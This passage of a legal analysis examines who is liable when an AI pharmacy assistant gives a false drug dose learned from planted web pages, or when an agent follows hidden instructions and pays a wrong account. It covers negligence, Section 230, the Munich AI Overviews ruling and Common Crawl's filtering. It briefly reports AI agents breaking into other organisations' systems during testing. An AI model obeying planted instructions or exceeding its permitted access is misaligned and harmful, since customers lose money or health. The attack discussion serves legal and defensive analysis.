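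The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, faced a similar problem with SQL injection, the database attack described earlier. Its complaint *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003) was against a clothing company whose website let a visitor read customers' credit card numbers in February 2002. The FTC pointed out that experts had warned about such attacks since at least 1997, that free protection had existed since 1998, and that successful attacks had been reported since 2000. Guess had not adequately tested its site for the weakness.

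The FTC charged Guess with misleading customers by promising that it always stored their data in encrypted form. The case ended in a settlement that, according to the FTC, required a comprehensive security programme. It is not a negligence precedent, but the complaint contains much of what a negligence claim would need: a well-known attack, a low-cost defence and a company that had not looked for the problem. In a later complaint, quoted by Nolan (2009) in *Deja Vu*, the FTC criticised another company for not using "simple, free or low-cost, and readily available defenses" against the same attack.

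Warnings about planted content are also several years old, but no equally good defence exists. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that current language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and untrusted content. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the centre's view that nobody may ever be able to stop these attacks completely.

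#### The objection that no defence is complete

A company could argue that it isn't careless to omit a defence that might have failed anyway. A lower court in *Dittman* accepted a similar argument, seeing no need to make employers pay for better security when there was "no true way to prevent data breaches altogether". One judge dissented, pointing out that a duty of care does not have to prevent all harm, and the state's supreme court later overturned the decision.

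The dissenting judge was right, because a good lock is worth fitting even though some burglars can pick it. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants developers to assume that attackers can confuse a model and to limit the resulting damage. In the payment variant, for example, the software could require a person to approve any payment to a new account. This would protect the customer even if the model failed to recognise the hidden command.

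The objection is stronger on causation, because the customer still has to show that the missing defence would probably have prevented this injury.

#### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a written rule on data poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It also covers inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which could include the page in version B. The article doesn't specify how many planted pages a filter must catch, so a court would still have to decide which measures were appropriate.

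The rule was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. A package of amendments known as the AI omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use. A pharmacy's assistant may not count as high-risk, as explained earlier.

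Even before those dates, a customer could cite Article 15 as evidence that data poisoning was a recognised danger when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Once the article applies, a breach may support a claim more strongly in some countries. German law, for instance, allows claims for breach of a statute meant to protect individuals, although courts have yet to decide whether Article 15 qualifies.

Separate duties cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document where the training data came from, how they filtered it and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. The developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and protect their models against attack. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says that the European Commission has been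 able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. One false dose is hardly a systemic risk, but a court could use the documents to see whether the developer had considered hostile pages.

#### Industry practice

A developer that filters its data as carefully as its competitors do has a good argument, but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

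A court could decide that all developers should check whether pages about drug doses are true, even if none of them currently do. The pharmacy's position is harder to defend, because pharmacists normally check doses against a reference work.

### When the only loss is money

The payment variant raises a different problem, because negligence law allows claims for pure economic loss only in limited situations. One reason is that a single mistake can cost many people money, with no clear limit on who can sue. A court may therefore never consider whether the developer was careless.

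*Dittman* also helps here because the employees had lost only money. The court allowed their claim because UPMC's duty came from general law, not from a contract. Business groups supporting UPMC argued that most states apply the restriction more broadly, so a victim elsewhere might lose. A victim who relied on false information, such as a fake customer service number, could also try a claim for negligent misstatement. English and American courts allow such claims in some relationships where one party reasonably relies on information the other supplies.

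Ramakrishnan wants courts to go further and require developers to take reasonable care not to release a model that does things that would be fraud or another deliberate wrong if a person did them. He cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a charity sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had committed fraud. The charity had lost only money, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud.

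This proposal doesn't quite fit the payment variant, because a human clerk who sends money to the wrong account on a forged instruction has been deceived and hasn't committed fraud. Ramakrishnan's other suggestion, to base the duty on people's clear expectations of safety, would work better. Anyone who lets an assistant make payments expects it not to follow instructions on a stranger's web page.

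### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to a general rule of strict liability because developers pay for the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it might make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if its decision was unjustified.

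He recognises that carelessness inside an AI company can be expensive to prove, and proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model's behaviour was clearly faulty, the customer's case on breach could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. He would treat plainly inaccurate health information differently from a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Recommending a dose far above the safe maximum looks like a malfunction, at least when the correct figure is easy to find.

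The attacker makes this doctrine harder to apply. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident. Under the Second Restatement, the evidence must sufficiently rule out other responsible causes, including the acts of third parties. If a skilled attacker could have fooled even a careful developer, a false dose is weaker evidence that the developer was careless. The stronger version would suit version A better, since the developer holds the records of how it filtered its data.

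#### The reply from supporters of strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law will miss some of the most important cases. As Ramakrishnan reports the argument, a model may fail in a way that no existing precaution could have prevented, so a court would find no careless act. Weil also thinks injured people will struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented the harm. He would make developers strictly liable and use subsidies to reward the wider benefits of AI.

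Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He quotes *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. He adds that courts often relax the rules on proving causation when the carelessness is clear.

For the dosage case, Ramakrishnan has the better argument, because a cheap precaution was available and a court can easily ask why nobody took it. Weil's point is stronger for a subtle backdoor that no reasonable test would catch. If releasing the model was still justified, negligence law would leave the injured person to bear the loss.

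Strict liability and negligence also create different incentives when a company can't afford to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion and a possible disaster costing $200 billion. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1 per cent risk of the disaster, while comprehensive measures cost $200 million and leave a 0.1 per cent risk. Under strict liability, the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected cost is $60 million with the basic measures and $205 million with the comprehensive ones. The basic measures are therefore cheaper for the developer, although they leave $1.8 billion more in expected harm. Negligence gives it a reason to spend more, because a careful company may not have to pay for the harm.

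#### Liability can discourage companies from looking

Ramakrishnan worries that both rules may discourage developers from investigating risks. Suppose a developer searches its training data and finds the 300 planted pages. The search could show that the developer was careful, but it also creates evidence that the pages were there and that the developer knew about them. A developer that never searched would have less evidence to hand over to the plaintiff. If the developer that searched then releases the model without fixing the problem, a jury may award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation.

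Supporters of strict liability can reply that their rule removes part of this problem, because a developer would have to pay for the harm whether or not it knew about the pages. Ramakrishnan only partly agrees, because knowledge would still matter for punitive damages. Evidence that the pages caused the injury would also be even more costly to the developer, which could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful. He suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate and disclose harm, but doubts that this would be enough. He concludes that regulators or independent experts should have the power to check that developers are looking for risks before anyone is hurt.

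### Laws and proposals on fault

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The pharmacy therefore can't avoid liability by saying that the assistant chose the dose by itself. But defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so both companies can still blame the attacker.

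The EU came closer to a general law on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring negligence claims under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

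The argument started again in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate that October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody would call an exploding phone charger innovative and its maker would have to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said the Act is sufficient, according to Jahangir's interview with Uuk.

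The AI Act sets safety duties and fines, but it doesn't give an injured customer a right to compensation. The EU's new product liability directive already covers defective software that injures someone, so the phone charger is not the best example of what is missing. A revived AI Liability Directive would matter more to the victim in the payment variant, whose loss the product rules exclude. That victim would still need a national law that allows negligence claims for lost money, because the 2022 proposal mainly made fault easier to prove and did not create a new right to compensation.

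## Immunity for passing on other people's content

Even a careless company may escape liability if the law protects it for passing on someone else's words. Traditional law offers little such protection. A newspaper that prints a reader's false accusation, for example, is generally as liable as the reader. In 1996 the US Congress made an exception for online services in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, and the EU has narrower exemptions. A developer has trouble using these laws when its chatbot makes something up, because nobody else wrote the falsehood, but it has a better argument when the chatbot repeats something an attacker planted.

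### What a company has to establish under Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service, or anyone who uses one, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another content provider supplied. To claim this immunity, a company must establish three elements, according to *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* on Eric Goldman's blog.

The company must provide or use an interactive computer service, which broadly means one that gives multiple users access to a server. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley think this definition almost certainly covers online AI services but may not cover a model that runs entirely on the user's device. The pharmacy's online assistant would qualify.

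Section 230 also requires that the claim treat the company as a publisher or speaker. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit looked at the duty the claimant said the company had. If that duty would oblige the company to monitor third-party content, Section 230 bars the claim. The customer's claim in the dosage case may therefore depend on which precaution they accuse the companies of omitting. Screening web pages for false doses looks a lot like monitoring other people's content, while checking the assistant's answers against a drug reference is easier to describe as a duty about the pharmacy's own service. Some claims about product design also fall outside Section 230. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a Georgia case over a Snapchat filter that allegedly encouraged users to speed.

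Finally, the information must come from another content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" (quoted in Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026), so two parties can be content providers for the same statement. Even if the developer proves that the attacker invented the false dose, it could still lose immunity because it may share responsibility for the answer the customer read.

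The pharmacy could argue that the other content provider is the developer, whose model composed the answer. Henderson and colleagues think that a site that only hosts another company's model probably has immunity even if the model's creator doesn't. But a pharmacy that writes the assistant's instructions and chooses which sites it searches does more than host a model.

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending a case early. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the law is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt, a site that covers technology law, objects that its main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed at the start. A company may now have to pay to defend a lawsuit for longer, even if it eventually wins.

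### The material contribution test

Taken literally, "in part" could make a search engine responsible for every page it shortens to fit the screen. Courts avoid this result by asking whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied a flat-sharing site immunity for requiring users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, because the site had written the allegedly discriminatory questions itself.

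The same court protected the review site Yelp in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016). A business owner argued that Yelp became an author when it turned users' ratings into a star score. The court disagreed because the ratings still came from users.

In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's preview of a web page ran together text about two unrelated court cases, so that a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, granted Google immunity because all the text came from someone else's page. The decision was generous to Google, since the page itself didn't accuse the man of anything.

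*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) reached the opposite result. A ten-year-old girl had died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge in her feed. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation. Earlier that summer, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's choices about what to show as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that the recommendation was therefore TikTok's own expression and not information from somebody else.

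Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites decisions from two other appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, that protected recommendation algorithms. Even the Third Circuit suggested that TikTok might have kept its immunity if the girl had found the video by searching for it. That remark helps the pharmacy in version B, because its assistant looked for pages only after the customer had asked a question, but it doesn't help with the next step, in which the assistant writes an answer.

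### Five things a model can do with a planted page

Henderson and colleagues argue that immunity depends on the technical design of the system. Applied to planted content, their analysis gives roughly this scale:

| Output | What the company adds | Chance of immunity |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the page | Selection and ranking | High |
| A verbatim quotation | Choice of passage and context | High, unless the context causes the harm |
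| A faithful summary | New wording, often in the company's own voice | Uncertain |
| A claim learned in training | The whole sentence | Low |
| An action by an agent | The action itself | Very low |

A link or quotation resembles the search results that courts have long protected. But a system can make a quotation misleading, and even dangerous, by taking it out of context. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that, when asked what to do during a seizure, answered with a medical page's list of things *not* to do.

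A faithful summary is the hardest case. Suppose the attacker's page gives a maximum of 12 tablets a day, and the assistant tells the customer that taking up to 12 is safe. The developer would argue that the attacker supplied the number that caused the injury, and that the model only changed the wording. *Kimzey* supports this argument, since Yelp had also turned other people's input into something new. The customer would reply that the assistant wrote the sentence and so was responsible "in part" for creating it.

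The customer has another good argument if the assistant left out the source. Someone who saw the dose on an unknown website might have doubted it, but here it looked like the pharmacy's own advice. The assistant arguably contributed to the harm by giving the false dose the pharmacy's authority, even though it copied the number correctly. The pharmacy would be in a stronger position if the assistant had named the website and quoted it.

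A claim learned in training is less like a search result, because the model generates the whole sentence from parameters influenced by billions of pages. Developers might say that the model just "remixes" its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail when the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it. In version A, the falsehood was already on 300 pages, so the developer's argument is stronger than usual.

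The developer would still have to show that the dose came from those pages and wasn't the model's own mistake. That requires tracing the dose to particular pages, which is unreliable for facts learned in training. A successful trace would also prove that the developer trained its model on false medical information, and the customer could use that proof if the immunity defence failed.

The case for immunity is weakest when the harm comes from an agent's action. In the payment variant, the victim complains that the assistant sent money to the wrong account, and a payment isn't a published statement. The developer could reply that the victim is suing it for failing to screen the attacker's page, and that this claim would impose a duty to monitor third-party content. The victim can avoid this objection by arguing that the software should have asked a person to approve the payment.

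Immunity therefore most plausibly covers some summaries and not others. It should cover an answer that quotes an identified page, but probably not one that presents the same dose as the pharmacy's own advice.

#### The case for wider immunity

Henderson and colleagues report that Jess Miers, a lawyer who has written in defence of Section 230, argues that it should also protect ChatGPT and similar tools because their outputs derive from third-party content. This argument is more persuasive for planted content than for facts the model invents, because the attacker created the planted falsehood. However, it gives little weight to the statute's words "in part". If a source somewhere in the training data were enough, a developer could claim immunity for almost any sentence its model produced.

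Miers also told Reason that it is hard to justify holding companies liable when a user deliberately gets around their reasonable safeguards. An attacker who plants pages is in a similar position to that user, although the injured customer didn't get around any safeguards. Miers's point is a reason to find that the company wasn't negligent, which the company can argue without any immunity.

Section 230 could also give the most protection to the models that are most vulnerable to planted content. Developers make models safer partly by paying people to write and rate answers, and Henderson and colleagues point out that this makes a developer look more like the author of its model's output. A developer that relies entirely on third-party content has a stronger claim to immunity, but its model is easier for outsiders to manipulate.

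### What courts and Congress have done so far

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the treatment of AI-generated summaries as "an issue of first impression", meaning one without precedent. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 in *Walters*, the defamation case discussed below.

The closest rulings are about advertising. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes *Bouck v. Meta*, in which scammers used Facebook and Instagram ads to lure people into buying a Chinese penny stock. The victims alleged that Meta's generative AI helped write the ads. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because Meta might have contributed enough to the ads to be a content provider itself. The same court reached a similar result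 in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), and in both cases it left the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact.

The judge in *Bouck* later dismissed the victims' case anyway because federal securities law overrode their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. In *Suddeth*, another case against Facebook from March 2026, the court accepted the Section 230 defence because the claimants had focused on how Facebook's algorithms spread the advertisements.

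*Bouck* helps the customer by showing that a scammer's involvement doesn't automatically protect the company whose AI worked on the text. The comparison isn't exact, because Meta allegedly helped the scammers improve their advertisements, whereas the pharmacy's assistant might only repeat the attacker's number. Section 230 still protects companies that merely distribute content. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss claims over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's store, although the claimants may amend their complaint.

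Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 doesn't protect generated text, and the two members of Congress who drafted the law have suggested the same. Their comments don't bind any court. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to remove the doubt, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Henderson and colleagues note that the bill can support either side, because Congress would not need to exclude generative AI if Section 230 already clearly excluded it.

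The AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products under federal law, could also make Section 230 less important, because a claim for defective design doesn't necessarily treat the developer as a publisher.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The most detailed judgment on who is responsible for an AI summary comes from a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026). In case 26 O 869/26, the court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The judgment is dated 28 May 2026 and became widely known in June.

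#### The facts

The claimants were a Munich publishing house and a related publisher of books and magazines. In January 2026, someone searched for the publishing house's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview's answer was yes. According to the overview, the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The overview also included advice for readers on what to do.

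The overview had confused the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected them, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days after the first complaint still produced much the same accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

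#### The reasoning and the remedy

Germany's highest civil court treats a search engine as an indirect participant in any harm its results cause. It generally has to act only when someone reports an obvious violation, because it can't check every page on the web. Google asked for the same treatment.

LG München I refused Google this immunity because the AI Overview presented an answer in its own words and structure. Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party that could influence how it worked. "Above all", the court said, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. Google could have found the error by comparing the summary with its sources. The court also thought that there was less reason to protect AI Overviews than ordinary search results, because people could use the internet well without them.

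Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every answer.

The court was also concerned that the publishers might have no remedy. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, there might be nobody responsible for a false statement that took some work to disprove.

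The publishers won an interim injunction, an order that applies while the dispute continues. Google may not repeat the listed accusations, and each violation could cost it up to €250,000. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests and ordered Google to pay 80 per cent of the court costs. It awarded no damages, because the publishers hadn't asked for any in these proceedings.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google's response that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and that it plans to appeal. There appears to be no appeal decision yet. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) observes that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood, which may make a higher court's view especially important.

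#### A faithful summary of a planted page

The overview in this case invented a connection, whereas the assistant in version B accurately repeats what the attacker wrote. Some of the court's reasons don't fit that situation:

| The court's reason | Google's overview | Faithful summary of a planted page |
|---|---|---|
| The AI used its own words and structure | Yes | Usually |
| The claim appeared in none of the sources | Yes | No |
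| Comparing the summary with its sources would reveal the error | Yes | No |
| The victim had nobody else to sue | Yes | No, but the attacker may be anonymous or have no money |

A higher court could therefore uphold the judgment and still limit it to claims that the AI invented. But one passage suggests that LG München I would go further. Google pointed out that some of the accusations, such as ignoring customers' enquiries, might have come from user reviews. The court answered that Google had made these claims its own by stating them in wording that the reviews didn't use. It added that reviews by unknown users prove nothing and that Google hadn't shown that it had checked them.

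By that reasoning, a company that paraphrases a planted page is responsible for the paraphrase. The passage is the best German authority for the customer in version B, although it is a short part of the judgment and the court didn't consider an attacker who was trying to deceive Google's AI.

The ruling would help less with the customer's claim for 200,000. A German court can order a company to stop a harmful statement even if the company wasn't at fault, but compensation under general tort law normally requires fault. The customer would have to combine the Munich reasoning with a negligence claim, or use the EU's product liability rules.

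Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) objects that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany and keep its search engine, but a chatbot company would have no service left if it stopped generating answers. A company that repeated a planted falsehood could reduce its risk by checking medical answers and quoting its sources, though it couldn't eliminate every error.

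### The EU exemptions for caching and hosting

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online service may be exempt from liability when it transmits, caches or hosts other people's information. The transmission exemption covers companies such as internet providers. The caching and hosting exemptions might seem to fit an AI company better, because it stores copies of web pages.

Caching means keeping a temporary copy so that information reaches other users more efficiently. Under Article 5, the service must not modify the information and must act quickly to remove its copy once it learns that the original is gone. A developer that turns pages into training data keeps them for a different purpose, and training converts their content into changes to the model's parameters. In version B, the assistant may hold a copy for only a few seconds, but it uses the copy to write something new.

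Hosting means storing information at a user's request. Article 6 protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The attacker never asked the developer to store the 300 pages, so the developer isn't hosting them. The EU's Court of Justice has also limited the exemption to services whose role is neutral and passive. Composing a medical answer is hard to describe as neutral and passive. LG München I refused to apply Article 6 to Google because Google had done more than host.

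According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, German courts stop treating an AI service as a neutral intermediary once they regard its output as the provider's own statement. Under Article 6(4), courts can still order a company that qualifies as a host to end or prevent a violation, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The UK has similar exemptions, based on an older EU directive.

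The biggest difference from Section 230 is that a European host can lose its exemption if it ignores a researcher's report of a planted page. Section 230 generally still protects a US company that knows about harmful third-party content. Losing the exemption doesn't make a European company liable, since the customer still has to prove a claim under some other law.

### What AI defamation cases show about fault

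If the company has no immunity, a claimant usually has to prove that it was at fault. In US defamation law, a private person generally has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a user that Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The judge initially let the case continue (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*), but OpenAI won without a trial in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the answer as fact. It also found neither negligence nor actual malice, because OpenAI had made extensive efforts to reduce such errors.

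These reasons are harder to apply to the dosage case. The pharmacy offers its assistant so that customers can rely on its answers, which makes a general warning less convincing. OpenAI's work on reducing invented facts wouldn't prove that another company had taken reasonable care against planted ones. The Munich court rejected the argument that users know to distrust AI, so the same warning could help a company in Georgia but not in Germany.

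In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, filed in 2025, a Minnesota solar company alleges that an AI Overview said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says that the linked pages didn't report any such lawsuit and that it lost customers. A court may have to decide whether the company must prove actual malice or only negligence.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over accusations by its earlier chatbot, Bard, that he committed sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the claim to continue. The judge relied on ordinary defamation rules at this stage and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). One of those questions is whether Google deliberately built bias against Starbuck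 into its model, as he alleges based on what the chatbot told him. The judge wouldn't reject this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence.

If planted pages caused a model to give a defamatory answer, the developer would at first have a good defence against a claim of actual malice, because nobody at the company may have seen the accusation. A complaint could weaken that defence, since a developer that receives proof that an accusation is false and lets its model keep repeating it may be acting recklessly. Someone who finds a false claim about themselves should therefore report it in writing and keep the reply.

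### The First Amendment defence

American developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) makes this argument for FIRE, a free speech organisation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), courts have treated damages for speech as government regulation, even in a lawsuit between private parties. Tone warns that developers facing broad liability would stop their models from discussing whole subjects, because they can't review each answer as a newspaper editor reviews an article.

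Tone compares a chatbot's general information to a book or a stranger's advice. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man drowned after the owner of a coal mine taunted him into jumping into a water-filled trench. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the owner wasn't liable for the taunts, because an adult can decide for himself whether to listen. People are likewise supposed to be able to judge what they read online.

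The argument is much weaker for a pharmacy's AI assistant. Tone accepts that professionals and other trusted speakers can owe a duty of care to their listeners, and a customer who asks a pharmacy about a dose is asking a trusted speaker. The argument is weaker still for an agent that sends money to a criminal, because the harm comes from an action rather than speech. Courts haven't settled these limits. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a current dispute over whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI from a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University.

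A developer may also find it awkward to use the First Amendment and Section 230 together, because it has to argue under Section 230 that the false dose is the attacker's information but may want to present the answer as its own protected expression under the First Amendment. It can plead the defences as alternatives, or rely on users' right to receive information instead of its own right to speak, but a judge who accepts that the answer is the developer's speech has a good reason to refuse it Section 230 immunity. The Third Circuit used much the same reasoning against TikTok in *Anderson*.

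## The organisation that crawls and archives the web

A crawl provider can argue much more convincingly than a developer that it only passes on other people's content, because it hands over its copies unchanged, while the developer's model writes the answer. But if the developer in version A of the dosage case got the 300 planted pages from such an archive, the customer may ask why nobody there filtered them out.

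### What Common Crawl collects and who uses it

The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers web data that they couldn't afford to collect themselves. It releases a new archive about once a month. The latest, announced in Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.20 billion pages, fetched from 34.2 million domains between 6 and 19 November. Common Crawl had not crawled about 768 million of the addresses before.

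Even so, a Common Crawl engineer told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that the archive covers a "very, very small" part of the web. Common Crawl generally takes a random selection of a site's pages, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. An attacker who put all 300 pages on one domain might therefore get only some of them into a given month's archive, but could leave them online for the next crawl.

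Common Crawl cuts off anything longer than 5 mebibytes but otherwise leaves filtering to dataset makers and developers. To help them, it has added labels from IBM's GneissWeb project that rate the quality of pages and sort them by topic, including medicine.

The archive supplied more than 80 per cent of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla finding that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of its data. None of these models' developers had to pay for the data. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that most of Common Crawl's funding comes from the Elbaz family's foundation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have also donated. Common Crawl says in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that donations from AI companies and other organisations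 meet a small fraction of its needs and that no donor controls what it collects or removes.

The terms of use put few restrictions on users but require them to indemnify Common Crawl, which means covering its damages and legal fees.

### Links, paid data and private crawlers

LAION, a German nonprofit, supplies links to images instead of copies. Its LAION-5B dataset, released in 2022, lists about 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, extracted from Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that uses lapsed domains. In an attack like this, LAION never holds the planted image, so it has even less chance than Common Crawl to notice it.

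A list of links is easier to correct than an archive. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a new version with 2,236 suspect links removed. But LAION couldn't recall the copies developers already had.

Commercial data sellers choose what to include, charge for it and can make promises about its quality. A developer that runs its own crawler has no outside provider to blame.

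### What a crawl provider could check

At one minute a page, one person would need about 20,000 working years to read the November crawl.

Software is faster but makes mistakes. Common Crawl searched the llms.txt files mentioned earlier for instructions aimed at the model. Locating the files in the archive cost about $0.30, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). Ten files matched the strictest test, but Search Engine Journal reports that only four contained real instructions to the model. Most of the others were documentation that quoted such instructions. This kind of search wouldn't find a page that simply states a false dose, because the page contains no instructions to the model.

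A language model could read the pages instead. The lowest price in Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* (2026) is 15 cents per million tokens. At that price, reading the November crawl would cost about $330,000 if pages average 1,000 tokens. If 2 per cent of the pages are medical and the GneissWeb labels pick them out, reading only those would cost about $6,600, which even a small nonprofit might be able to afford.

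But the model would also need the right dose for each drug, illness and age group. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those 44 million medical pages, Common Crawl would have to deal with 440,000 false alarms every month.

Several other measures are cheaper and don't require anyone to decide what is true:

| Measure | What Common Crawl does now | Use in the dosage case |
|---|---|---|
| Dating each capture | Records the time of every fetch | Shows that a page was online before training |
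| Hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of a page's contents | Stores a hash with each capture | Shows whether two copies are identical |
| Publishing notices of known bad pages | Publishes a registry of opt-out requests, which could serve as a model | Lets developers drop the pages before training |
| Removing pages on request | Leaves them out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools, but doesn't edit old files | Helps developers who haven't yet downloaded the pages |

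### The customer's claims against a free archive

To win a negligence claim, the customer would have to show that Common Crawl owed them a duty of care. The claim wouldn't fail just because the two had never dealt with each other, since a drinks factory can owe a duty to a stranger who buys a bottle from a shop. But the factory controls what goes into the bottle, while Common Crawl copies what other people publish and tells its users so. A court would probably find it reasonable to leave medical checks to the developer and the pharmacy, which know what the assistant is for and can compare its answers with a drug reference.

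Causation is another problem. If the developer's own crawler also fetched the planted pages, the model might have learned the false dose without Common Crawl's copies.

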